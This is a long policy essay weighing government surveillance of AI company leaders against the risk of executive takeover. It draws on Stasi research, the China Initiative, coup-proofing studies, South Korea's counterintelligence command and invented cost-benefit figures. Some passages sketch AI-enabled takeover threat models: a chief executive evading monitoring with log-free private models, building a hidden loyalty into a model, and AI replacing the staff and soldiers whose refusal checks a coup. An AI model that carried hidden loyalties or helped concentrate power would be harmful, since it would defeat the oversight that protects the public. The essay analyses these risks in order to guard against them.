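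A simple comparison of counties would be misleading because the Stasi might have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the government, and that distrust might have persisted for reasons unrelated to the Stasi. The three economists dealt with this problem by using differences in surveillance between Stasi districts. The central government in Berlin made almost all political decisions, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could therefore have the same laws but different numbers of informers.

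The economists compared pairs of such counties. They predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district, which removed differences that arose from conditions in the county itself. They also checked the same counties in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, and found that those that would later have more informers did not differ significantly from their neighbours in voter turnout, unemployment or support for extremist parties.

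The outcome data came from a long-running survey of German households. The researchers assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell, and followed them even if they later moved. Counties averaged 38 active informers per 10,000 people. The table shows the estimated effect of about 14 more informers per 10,000, or one standard deviation (a measure of how much counties varied).

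| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

The effect on trust is modest. The fall in income is about what one would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling, so lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the economic damage. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per head where there were more informers. The 2019 version does not include patents among its main outcomes, so this is weaker evidence that surveillance discouraged invention. The study appeared in the *Journal of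 the European Economic Association* in 2021, and its abstract still reports lasting damage to trust.

The study's main weakness is that districts might have differed in other ways that affected people's later lives. The researchers answer that districts could not make their own laws, and they found no significant differences in industry or population between the paired counties. But there were only 14 districts outside East Berlin, so the study had few surveillance strategies to compare. Every county also had informers, so the study measures the effect of more surveillance compared with less, not with none.

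An American AI company is very different from East Germany, where someone could lose a university place or a promotion because of an informer's report. The closest parallel is that the FBI can recruit employees as informants during an assessment, which would leave their colleagues unsure whom to trust.

### Scientists under suspicion

Of the groups in these studies, American scientists with ties to China are the most similar to AI researchers. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The problem was real, and in 2021 a jury convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But in many cases against academics, prosecutors accused the scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants, not of spying.

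Some of these cases failed. FBI agents followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for almost two years and found no evidence of spying. Prosecutors charged him with concealing his work for a Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in 2021 after a jury deadlocked. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) counted 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

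The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said he had found no evidence of bias in its decisions to prosecute. He acknowledged that grouping the cases under one name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, as the programme was ending, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in permanent or tenure-track jobs at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so few seem to have been hostile to the United States.

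These percentages may be too high. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. Nobody had surveyed the same people before 2018, and anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic may have added to their fear. Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on published papers to show that more Chinese-origin scientists were leaving American institutions for China. But that movement had begun before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot explain all of it.

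*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied research output. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, began asking universities about scientists who might have undisclosed foreign ties. *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, *Science*, 2023) reported that 103 of the 246 scientists under scrutiny lost their jobs. Most never faced criminal charges, but like J. Robert Oppenheimer, they could lose their positions without the government proving a crime.

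Jia and colleagues compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere, using data on more than 113,000 scientists and their publications from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, the productivity of the group with Chinese collaborators fell relative to the other group's, especially when the measure included the impact of their papers. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on work with China.

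The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in research funding. It cannot fully separate the effects of the NIH inquiries from those of the China Initiative, visa restrictions or the closing of China's borders during the pandemic. Losing a useful collaborator would also reduce even an unafraid scientist's output. Still, only a few hundred people were under investigation, and the decline appeared across a group many times larger.

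*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with different data. It estimated that rising anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Chinese graduate students also became less likely to choose American doctoral programmes and more likely to go to other English-speaking countries.

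### How company leaders might respond

None of these researchers studied powerful executives, and no published survey appears to have asked AI company staff how they would react to government surveillance. Surveillance might deter a chief executive from plotting to take control of a state, much as it seems to have deterred some people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. But those readers lost very little by choosing another article. An executive with that aim would lose far more by giving it up, and would probably look for a way around the surveillance first.

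A chief executive could hold sensitive conversations in person and run an AI model on private computers that keep no logs. He could move some of his research abroad, where another government might welcome him. A large data centre would be hard to move, but the studies of scientists suggest that some of his researchers would be willing to go. He could also try to win the president's favour, so that the agencies watching him had less reason to act on what they found. This would be the worst response for anyone who fears an alliance between a president and an AI company.

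### Why frightened staff could make a plot easier

Ordinary employees are one of the main obstacles to a plot by their chief executive, but they have fewer ways to protect themselves than he does. An engineer might notice an unexplained change to a model's training, refuse to turn off a log, or warn the board. Fear of surveillance could make her less likely to do any of these things. This is an inference from the studies of other groups, because nobody has tested it inside an AI company.

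An employee with a vague suspicion might start by searching for earlier cases, asking a colleague whether he had noticed the same thing, and writing down what she had seen. If she believed that the FBI was reading the company's messages, she might worry that her questions would make her look like a conspirator. If she suspected that a colleague was an informant, she might not ask him. She would also probably be in a minority, at least at first, and Stoycheff's experiment suggests that such people are the most likely to keep quiet.

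Foreign-born researchers would risk the most, because they could lose a visa or a security clearance if they were investigated. The scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey were afraid even though most had secure jobs. Staff who favour strict limits on AI might have another reason to stay silent if they knew that police were already monitoring AI's critics.

A small drop in each person's willingness to speak could matter a great deal. Suppose ten employees could notice a plot, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear halves each person's chance to 10%, that figure falls to about 65%. If automation has left only three such employees, the same halving lowers the chance of a report from about 49% to 27%. These percentages are invented, and in practice one person's courage or silence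 would affect the others. But if fear had an effect on this scale, surveillance would have to catch a good many plots to make up for the warnings it suppressed.

Surveillance could also make some employees more willing to speak. An employee who feared her chief executive might be relieved to know that the FBI was investigating him, and might tell an agent what she would not have told the board. This seems most likely if she trusted the agency and knew that it was interested only in him. A broad search for spies or disloyal staff would be much less reassuring. It would also give a plotter a real excuse to demand more access, whereas the chief executive in AI Futures Project's story had to invent one.

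## What coup-proofing has done in other countries

American history is a poor guide to whether surveillance can stop a seizure of power, because nobody has ever overthrown the federal government. Rulers elsewhere have often faced this danger. *Coups and regimes*, an online statistical study, counts 491 coup attempts since 1950, or roughly one for every 25 years of a country's existence. About half succeeded. Many of the rulers had taken precautions, and political scientists have studied the effects of those precautions.

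### The guardianship dilemma

A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can reduce the risk by choosing guards who owe their positions to him, but guards loyal to one person rather than to the law may act for him against the legislature, the courts or the opposition. An agency that watched AI company leaders on the president's behalf would be a guard of this kind.

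In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the danger to the ruler is often overstated. In their mathematical model, a ruler decides how competent a general to hire, from which social group, and how many resources to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever holds power afterwards must face a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

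Let S be the general's strength (his competence multiplied by his resources), and let T be the size of the outside threat. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. The chances of success are then:

Coup succeeds = S / (S + 1)

General defeats the outside threat = S / (S + T)

Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Serving the ruler is worth b, which lies somewhere in between. A coup attempt costs him c whether or not it succeeds. The model assumes that b + c is less than 1, so every general would rather rule than serve if he could be sure of winning. His expected payoffs are:

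Loyalty = b × S / (S + T)

Coup = S / (S + 1) × S / (S + T) − c

Comparing the two shows that he stays loyal when:

T ≥ (S / c) × [S / (S + 1) − b − c]

For example, suppose b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their illustrations, and the general is three times as strong as the ruler's defences.

| Outside threat (T) | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | The general's choice |
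|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | Coup |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Loyalty, since the model settles ties this way |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | Loyalty |

A serious threat facing the ruler makes the general more loyal, because he would face it himself if he took power. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, the new government had to fight the same Tuareg rebellion.

If the ruler also knows how serious the threat is, no coups occur in the model. She hires the most competent general from a group that benefits from her rule. If he would still be tempted to betray her, she gives him fewer resources. This keeps her in office, but it may leave the state too weak to deal with its enemies.

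The dilemma returns when only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who underestimates the threat gives the general too weak a force to defeat it, while one who overestimates it gives him a strong force and no enemy serious enough to keep him loyal. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame disloyalty on disagreement about threats rather than on the threats themselves. They cite research finding that coups are less common during wars and international crises. This fits their model, but they acknowledge that an army at war may also have fewer opportunities for a coup.

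An agency that watched AI company leaders would know far more than the president about the threat they posed, and its budget and powers would depend on his believing the threat was serious. If the agency exaggerated the threat, or honestly overestimated it, he would give it more power than he should. An American agency seems much more likely to use that power for leverage, as Hoover's FBI did with Congress, than to attempt a coup. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about relying on the agency to assess the threat than as a prediction of what the agency would do.

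The model also includes only the ruler and the general. It counts the ruler's survival as success, even if the guard keeps her in office by jailing the opposition. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can betray a ruler without attempting a coup, by refusing to put down an uprising. Dictators have good reason to fear such a refusal, but in a democracy it can be one of the last protections against an executive takeover.

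### Rival forces, loyal officers and overlapping agencies

*Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), the standard description of the practice, examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers set up armed forces parallel to the regular army and gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the regime. They also created several internal security agencies with overlapping responsibilities, so that, in Quinlivan's account, the agencies constantly monitored one another. These measures took money and attention away from fighting foreign enemies and reduced the states' military power.

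A ruler who appoints loyalists usually shuts other groups out. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Burundi. After its monarchy fell in 1966, most of the 17 officers on the ruling council were from the Tutsi minority and only three were from the Hutu majority. They also describe research on sub-Saharan Africa by Philip Roessler, who argues that such precautions can create the enemies they are meant to stop. When a ruler acts against members of the elite he suspects, they become more afraid of him and more willing to use force. If he has already removed them from the army, they are more likely to start a civil war than to attempt a coup.

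A president could apply each of these measures to the AI industry. Dividing government contracts among several companies would be like creating rival forces, and would limit each company's power without invading anyone's privacy. Pressing boards to appoint friendly executives would be much more dangerous, because it could produce the alliance between a president and an AI company that nonplus considers one of the likeliest routes to extreme power. Overlapping agencies would protect the president from any one spy chief, but several agencies would then keep files on a company leader instead of one.

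### Whether rival forces stop coups

The best evidence concerns counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, secret police, militias or other forces outside the army's command. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book on the subject, De Bruin (2021) explains that she collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced their armies and survived, which made it hard to tell whether these other forces had saved them.

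De Bruin (2018) reported in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers with rival forces, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin also studied 16 attempts in detail, 12 of which failed. The rival forces helped mainly because their members had reason to fight back, since a new regime might disband them. They did less to prevent plotters from coordinating.

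De Bruin's results for different kinds of force are more relevant to AI. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her book, the risk of a coup attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new intelligence service or a popular militia. She found no significant change after the creation of a presidential guard or a militarised police force. A unit that watched AI company leaders would be most like an intelligence service. Rival forces seem to defeat coups by physically resisting them, but this unit would collect information and could not physically resist a takeover.

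However, rulers who expect a coup are also the most likely to create a new intelligence service, so the risk of a coup may have led to the new service, not the other way round. De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot show which caused the other. Her explanation, that rival forces cause resentment in the army, is plausible, but it does not justify concluding that a new surveillance unit would push an AI company leader into a plot.

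Several studies cited by Powell (2017) are more favourable, finding that coup-proofing makes coups less likely. According to McMahon and Slantchev, Powell's earlier research found that measures such as parallel forces and extensive domestic surveillance reduced both the number of coup attempts and their chance of success. This is the strongest statistical support for the idea that watching potential plotters works, but Powell's measure combined several kinds of institutions, so the finding does not isolate the effect of surveillance.

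*The Myth of Coup-proofing* is more sceptical, arguing that sophisticated coup-proofing in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 gave rulers more time in office but left them at high risk of a coup. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that his own research has also left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Researchers may disagree partly because some examine every coup-proofing measure together and others examine only rival forces. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that what works depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting.

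Coup-proofing can also make a failed plot more violent. De Bruin found that a coup attempt was more likely to become a civil war if the ruler had an armed force that rivalled the army. Her example is the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless but another in 1965 turned into a civil war. Inkstick's *Civil workshopping part II* describes research by Theodore McLauchlin, who argues that officers whom a ruler keeps away from the capital can gradually build networks while avoiding surveillance. A company leader who moved research abroad to escape the FBI would be doing something similar.

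### Purges and secret police

A ruler who has information about potential rivals can use it to remove them. Jun Koga Sudduth's 2017 study of elite purges in dictatorships found that dictators tended to purge when their rivals were temporarily unable to stage a coup, rather than when those rivals were most threatening. One such time is just after the dictator has taken power in a coup himself. Attacking strong rivals is dangerous because it gives them a reason to act at once.

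A failed coup can give a leader an opportunity to act against his opponents. De Bruin points to Turkey, where President Erdoğan survived an attempt in 2016 and then purged soldiers and officials, arrested political opponents and closed news organisations. If American agencies exposed a real plot by one AI company leader, the president would have a similar chance to act against other company leaders who had nothing to do with it, and his files on them would help him choose whom to accuse.

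In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that rulers must choose which threat their secret police should prepare for. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides his secret police into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. These agencies share little information, have few sources among ordinary people and compete to look tough, so they use more violence against a wider range of people. A single agency that recruits broadly can identify opponents more precisely and needs less violence, but it is also a greater danger to the ruler.

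Greitens relies on detailed histories of a few countries. In Taiwan, state violence declined after Chiang Kai-shek brought his competing security agencies under more unified control in the 1950s. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos made his security forces more divided and exclusive, and violence increased. A few cases cannot prove a general rule, but comparing different periods within each country strengthens the argument.

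A security agency can be less violent without having less control. The Stasi was a single agency that relied more on surveillance than on killing. A well-informed American agency would probably be less likely to harass the wrong company leader, but it would have better material for pressuring the leader it meant to target.

### Armies and AI companies

Almost all these findings concern soldiers, and AI companies command no troops today. The military evidence also comes largely from autocracies and unstable democracies. De Bruin notes that her book is about traditional military coups, not self-coups, in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States.

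The difference weakens the case both for and against surveillance. Secret services can catch military plotters through their accomplices, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would detect a company leader who needs none. The findings about backlash may not apply to company leaders either. An officer who fears arrest may be able to act immediately with the troops he has, while a chief executive who learned of an investigation could not order his engineers to finish building a hidden loyalty into an AI model overnight.

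LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that the best predictor of a coup was how much influence the armed forces already had in the government. That influence mattered more than six times as much as the next variable. The finding comes from a single student project, and predictors are not necessarily causes. Still, if something similar were true of AI companies, the influence of their systems and staff inside the government would deserve more attention than what their leaders said in private.

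### How democracies end

A democracy can end because its elected leader stays in power. Studies of how rulers lose power don't count such cases, so they make coups look like the main danger. McMahon and Slantchev cite research by Milan Svolik which found that coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz reported in their 2016 article *How Democracies Fall Apart* that coups ended 64% of the democracies that collapsed between 1946 and 1999. From 2000 to 2010, elected leaders who gradually concentrated power accounted for 40% of the failures, about the same share as coups. In work published in 2019, Svolik found that elected leaders have ended more democracies than soldiers have since the end of the Cold War.

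Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes how traditional coups and self-coups became less common. Instead, elected leaders weakened the courts, the press and the opposition step by step, often through laws passed by a friendly legislature. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using V-Dem, a large dataset built on experts' ratings of democracies. In most recent cases of decline, the leader had come to office legally and eroded democracy gradually.

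These counts include more than executive takeovers, because some of the steps were legal in form. They are also sensitive to how researchers decide when a democracy has ended, since few democracies fail in any decade. They describe how democracies have failed and don't measure how likely a rich, long-established democracy is to fail.

The direction of the change still matters for the proposal to watch company leaders, because the agencies would report to elected leaders, who have become the most common threat to democracies. Personal files would be especially useful to a leader who wants to weaken his opponents gradually and by legal means, because the files would help him choose whom to investigate, whom to audit and whom to win over.

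None of the standard datasets has a category for a takeover by a company leader. Business leaders have backed coups, but they have generally needed soldiers to carry them out, and AI might change that. Past cases can show how often presidents have abused their position, but they cannot provide an equivalent figure for the heads of AI companies.

### South Korea's counterintelligence command: 1979 and 1980

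South Korea's military counterintelligence command failed in both ways the guardianship dilemma suggests. Its chief used it to take over the state, and a later president used it against the legislature.

Park Chung-hee, an army general, seized power in 1961. To guard against another coup, he divided his protection among several agencies, including the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), a powerful presidential bodyguard and the Defense Security Command. His government created the command in 1977 by merging the counterintelligence units of the army, navy and air force. It caught spies and protected military secrets, but it also watched officers for signs of disloyalty.

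In March 1979 Park put the command under Chun Doo-hwan, a general he trusted. The command was supposed to detect private factions of army officers, but Chun led one himself, called Hanahoe, and was very unlikely to report it.

On 26 October 1979 the head of the KCIA shot dead Park and the chief of his bodyguard. The two security chiefs had been bitter rivals, so the competition that was supposed to keep Park safe seems to have contributed to his death. The government declared martial law, and Chun's command took charge of a joint investigation into the killing, which gave Chun authority over the KCIA, the police and the prosecutors.

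Chun used the investigation to remove his superior. On 12 December his men arrested Jeong Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, as a suspect in the assassination, without first getting the president's approval. Chun's allies moved troops into Seoul. Officers loyal to Jeong tried to organise a response by telephone, but the command had tapped the army's lines with equipment meant for detecting coups and could hear their plans.

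In April 1980 Chun took over the KCIA as well. In May he had the government extend martial law to the whole country, and his forces arrested opposition leaders and closed the National Assembly. Soldiers killed many protesters in the city of Gwangju. By September he was president. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld his convictions for mutiny and insurrection in 1997.

### The martial law attempt of 2024

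The command continued to operate after South Korea returned to democracy. In 1990 a soldier who had worked there revealed that it was keeping files on about 1,300 civilians, including opposition politicians. The government reorganised it in 2018 after a plan to impose martial law came to light. The Korea Herald's *South Korea's military counterintelligence command reform takes shape, concerns remain* notes that the command changed its name and structure several times, but a single chain of command kept control of intelligence, criminal investigations and the monitoring of personnel.

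On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The command's chief, Yeo In-hyung, had attended the same high school as Yoon and the defence minister. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it found that the minister had told Yeo to locate 14 people, including the assembly's speaker and party leaders, so that troops could arrest them if necessary. Yeo had then asked the civilian intelligence service to help find them.

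The attempt failed within hours because legislators managed to meet and vote against martial law. The Constitutional Court credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Their half-heartedness was the kind of disloyalty Paine describes, and it protected the legislature from the president. According to the argument about AI-enabled coups, machines would remove this protection.

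In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment, and he appealed. Yeo was on trial in January over allegations that he had sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command involved in martial law bid* (2026). Whatever the outcome of Yeo's trial, the Constitutional Court's findings show that Yoon's government turned to the command to find its political opponents.

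### Breaking up the command

In January 2026, a reform committee recommended that the defence ministry dismantle the counterintelligence command, and the ministry agreed. It had already told legislators that the command's combination of intelligence and investigative powers was "excessive". Bahk (2026) reported the detailed plan in June in *Defense ministry to dismantle counterintelligence command*. The government dissolved the command in August after 49 years.

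Three organisations now share the old command's work. The Defense Counterintelligence Headquarters looks for spies and other threats but cannot investigate crimes. The Defense Security Support Group inspects how military units protect classified information and finds out how breaches happened. A unit in the Criminal Investigation Command can search property and pursue suspects. The Korea Herald explains that a suspected leak of defence technology might involve all three, whereas the old command could have handled it from the first tip to the criminal case.

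The ministry also abolished the monitoring of service members' activities and the collection of unofficial assessments of officers. South Korea still has to worry about North Korean spies, but the government decided that it could continue counterintelligence without monitoring officers' personal loyalty.

Critics fear that the division will make real spies harder to catch. Investigators often begin with fragments of information, and the three organisations must now decide when to share them. If the counterintelligence officers pass on a case too early, they may alert the suspect, but if they wait too long, he may destroy the evidence. The Herald Business' *Defense Counterintelligence Command dissolved after 49 years as two successor bodies launch* reports that a joint council will share information and coordinate responses. This should help with espionage cases, but it also partly reverses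 the division.

The reform left two other weaknesses. The new criminal investigation unit inherited the power to run joint investigations under martial law, a power Chun used to take control of the other agencies in 1979. All three organisations also report to the defence minister. An unnamed ministry official warned The Korea Herald that the reform "may disperse functions without fully dispersing control" unless there are effective checks on how the minister uses the three organisations. In December 2024 the defence minister gave Yeo the list of people to find.

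## Weighing the two dangers, and safeguards that change the result

No AI company leader has seized control of a state, so nobody can measure how likely that is. Any comparison with the danger from presidents has to use invented numbers, but it still shows which assumptions decide the result and how much each would have to change to reverse it.

### Six false alarms a year

Suppose an agency watches 300 company leaders. In any year, each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of plotting to seize power, so there is about a 1% chance that one of the 300 is doing so. The agency assesses everyone once a year. It flags 80% of real plotters and 2% of innocent people, which would be impressive for a test of what people secretly intend. On average:

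True alerts a year = 300 × 1/30,000 × 0.8 = 0.008

False alerts a year = 300 × 0.02 = 6

Share of alerts that are true = 0.008 / 6.008, or about 1 in 750

The second line treats all 300 people as innocent, which makes almost no difference to the result. The agency would raise about six false alarms a year and one true alarm every 125 years. If the false alarms were spread randomly among the 300 people, the agency would wrongly flag about 55 of them at least once in ten years.

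An alert would still raise the chance that a person was plotting by a factor of 40. But an official who knew that the agency caught 80% of plotters might assume that a flagged person was probably guilty, when the true chance was about 0.13%. A second check of the same quality would raise it to about 5% if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, though, because an innocent chief executive who meets generals, raises money abroad and uses a model without logs would look suspicious both times.

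The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Chance that a given person is plotting | Innocent people flagged | False alarms a year | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | 2% | 6 | 1 in 750 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2% | 6 | 1 in 76 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1 in 38 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 1 in 5 |

For half the alerts to be true in the original case, the agency could flag only one innocent person in 37,500 each year.

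The FBI's search for "subversives" had a similar problem. Federal auditors estimated that about 2% of its investigations gave advance knowledge of anything. That is well above 1 in 750, but the Church Committee noted that the auditors' sample included only 14 such instances, and that most concerned speeches, demonstrations or meetings. The FBI objected that the auditors had concentrated on individuals rather than groups. The auditors replied that they had also looked at enough files on organisations to conclude that the FBI generally did not report advance knowledge of planned violence.

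A false alarm can also seem more serious as it moves up through a government. James Ahern, a former police chief in New Haven, Connecticut, told the senators about FBI reports that had led the government to position troops near his city. The reports consisted almost entirely of unchecked threats and rumours that he had already seen, many of which his officers had dismissed. By the time Hoover sent them to the president, they seemed to describe a coming catastrophe. A president who received six reports a year about possible coup plots might react in the same way.

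### A rule for comparing the dangers

Monitoring company leaders does more good than harm only if:

p × d × L > a × A + C

- p is the yearly chance of a plot by a company leader that would otherwise succeed.
- d is the share of those plots that monitoring would stop.
- L is the harm from a successful plot.
- a is the yearly chance of an executive takeover that monitoring would add.
- A is the harm from an executive takeover.
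- C is every other cost of monitoring in a year, in the same units as L and A.

Suppose p is 1%, d is 0.3, the two kinds of takeover are equally harmful, and monitoring has no other costs. The harms then cancel out of the comparison, and monitoring does more good than harm only if a is less than 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percentage points a year. If monitoring added a 1 in 300 yearly chance of an executive takeover, it would do more harm than good.

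Monitoring stops only 30% of plots, though the agency flags 80%, because someone still has to recognise the true alert among some 750 and act on it in time. The value of p may be too high, because it matches the 1% yearly chance of a plot in the false-alarm example only if every plot would succeed. If only one plot in ten would succeed, p is 0.1%.

| Change from the starting case | Limit on a (percentage points a year) |
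|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Successful plots are ten times rarer (p = 0.1%) | 0.03 |
| Monitoring stops one plot in 20 (d = 0.05) | 0.05 |
| An executive takeover does half as much harm (A = L/2) | 0.60 |
| Other costs each year equal 0.1% of L | 0.20 |
| Plots are twice as common and easier to stop (p = 2%, d = 0.6) | 1.20 |

AI Futures Project's guesses of 2% to 20%, spread evenly over ten years, would make p about 0.2% to 2%. With d at 0.3, the limit on a would be 0.06 to 0.6 percentage points. People who disagreed only about p could therefore reach opposite conclusions about monitoring.

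Estimating a is no easier. If the existing chance of an executive takeover were 1% a year, a limit of 0.3 percentage points would mean monitoring could make a takeover up to 30% more likely before it did more harm than good. If the existing chance were 3%, the limit would be a 10% increase. No source gives a reliable figure for the United States, but since the Cold War, elected leaders have ended more democracies than soldiers have, so it would be rash to assume the chance is close to zero. Monitoring could plausibly increase it, because a president who wanted to take over with AI would need at least one company's help, and private files would give him a way to get it.

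The other harms, C, are certainly not zero. They include harm to people wrongly flagged, the money spent, political misuse that falls short of a takeover, and the chilling effect, which agencies sometimes want. One FBI memo quoted by the Church Committee recommended more interviews with New Left activists to encourage "paranoia" and make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". A country suffers these harms every year, even if nobody ever plots anything, though they may look small compared with the loss of a democracy.

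### If the executive is the plotter's ally

The rule so far assumes that the executive wants to stop the plot. But nonplus feared an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company, in which case the head of government would be part of the plot.

Suppose half of the plots in the starting case have the president's support. Monitoring can stop only plots from the other half, whose yearly chance is 0.5%, so the limit on a falls to 0.15 percentage points. The president could also use the files to pressure rival companies or to find out who might expose him. If this made the allied plots 30% more likely to succeed, it would add another 0.15 points to the yearly chance of an executive takeover, which would reach the limit before counting any other abuse.

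If every plot had the president's support, monitoring would have no benefit, however skilled the agents were, because they would report to someone who was part of the plot. The numbers are invented, but this result does not depend on them.

### The case for watching company leaders

People outside an AI company might get no warning of a plot. Stix and colleagues explain that a company could make its AI far more capable almost entirely through better software. It would not need many more chips or new data centres, which outsiders have used to track progress. It could also keep its best model for internal use, so nobody else could test it. Corporate wrongdoing usually involves other people and leaves a paper trail, but a chief executive who relied on AI might need few accomplices and leave few records.

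A plot could also move too fast for ordinary oversight. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then suppose that a company uses AI to raise this to nine times a year. The company would then make a normal year's progress in six months, since 9ᵗ = 3 when t = 0.5 years. During a year-long investigation, it would make two years' progress at the old rate. The example is hypothetical, and they assume smooth progress, but an agency that waited for clear evidence might well be too late.

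The harm from a takeover might also be permanent. A country can reform an agency that has abused its powers, as the United States partly did in the 1970s, but a dictator with a loyal AI workforce might never lose power. Someone who accepts this might tolerate a great many false alarms to prevent one takeover.

Surveillance sometimes catches people before they act. The Church Committee described an informant who revealed a plan to ambush police officers, and two others who learned at a meeting of a plan to dynamite two city blocks. When the Secret Service asked the FBI to check people who had applied to cover a foreign leader's visit as reporters, the FBI's files linked one applicant to violent groups. Investigators then found weapons and a plot to assassinate the leader.

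Even critics of intelligence abuses accept part of this argument. Canada's McDonald Commission investigated unlawful acts by the national police. *Information Collection Methods* (1981), a chapter in its report, concludes that a security agency needs some secret and intrusive methods, because those who pose the most serious threats hide what they are doing.

### The case against

The argument from secrecy supports inspecting a company's systems more than watching its leaders. Stix and colleagues fear that outsiders will not know what a model can do or who is using it. An agent reading a chief executive's bank records would not learn these things. The FBI's successes involved explosives, weapons and groups that an informant could join, and the would-be assassin had already been active in violent groups. A company leader working alone with an AI model might have none of these.

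The argument from permanence applies to both dangers. If AI would make a company leader's dictatorship permanent, it would probably do the same for a president's. Raising both L and A makes the other costs relatively less important, but it does not change how p × d compares with a. The argument favours monitoring only if a takeover by a company leader would be worse or harder to reverse than one by a president, which seems doubtful because a president would start with an army and a claim to be the lawful ruler.

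A president who came to believe that AI could enable a coup might try to make sure that any coup benefited his own side, instead of preventing one. He could install allies to supervise or run the AI companies, act against people he disliked, and even speed up the race with China. No one has shown that a president is doing this to prepare for a coup, and a president could appoint friendly supervisors without monitoring anyone. But a monitoring programme would give him a respectable reason to appoint those supervisors, and information about the people they were meant to control.

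He would also be taking a risk, because only a very small group can end up in control and allies can turn on one another. Park Chung-hee trusted Chun Doo-hwan with South Korea's counterintelligence command, and Chun used it to take power after Park's death. A far-sighted leader might therefore prefer limits that bind everyone, but monitoring controlled by the president does not limit what the president can do.

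The case for monitoring is strongest if company leaders are much more dangerous than presidents and their plots would leave evidence in their private lives. It is hard to believe both, because the fear of company leaders rests partly on the assumption that AI would let them act without accomplices, which would leave less evidence to find. The case against a monitoring programme without safeguards is therefore stronger than the case for it.

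### Six safeguards and what they change

Most safeguards would lower *a*, the added chance of an executive takeover. Some would also lower *d*, because agents would start later or share less.

Requiring a criminal predicate would do the most to reduce false alarms. The Church Committee recommended limiting the FBI to investigating conduct rather than ideas or associations, as Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had urged in 1924. It would still have allowed investigations of foreign spying and, in narrow circumstances, of terrorist violence that had not yet happened. The committee made this recommendation despite a rise in terrorist bombings, from 24 in 1973 to 89 in 1975 by the FBI's count.

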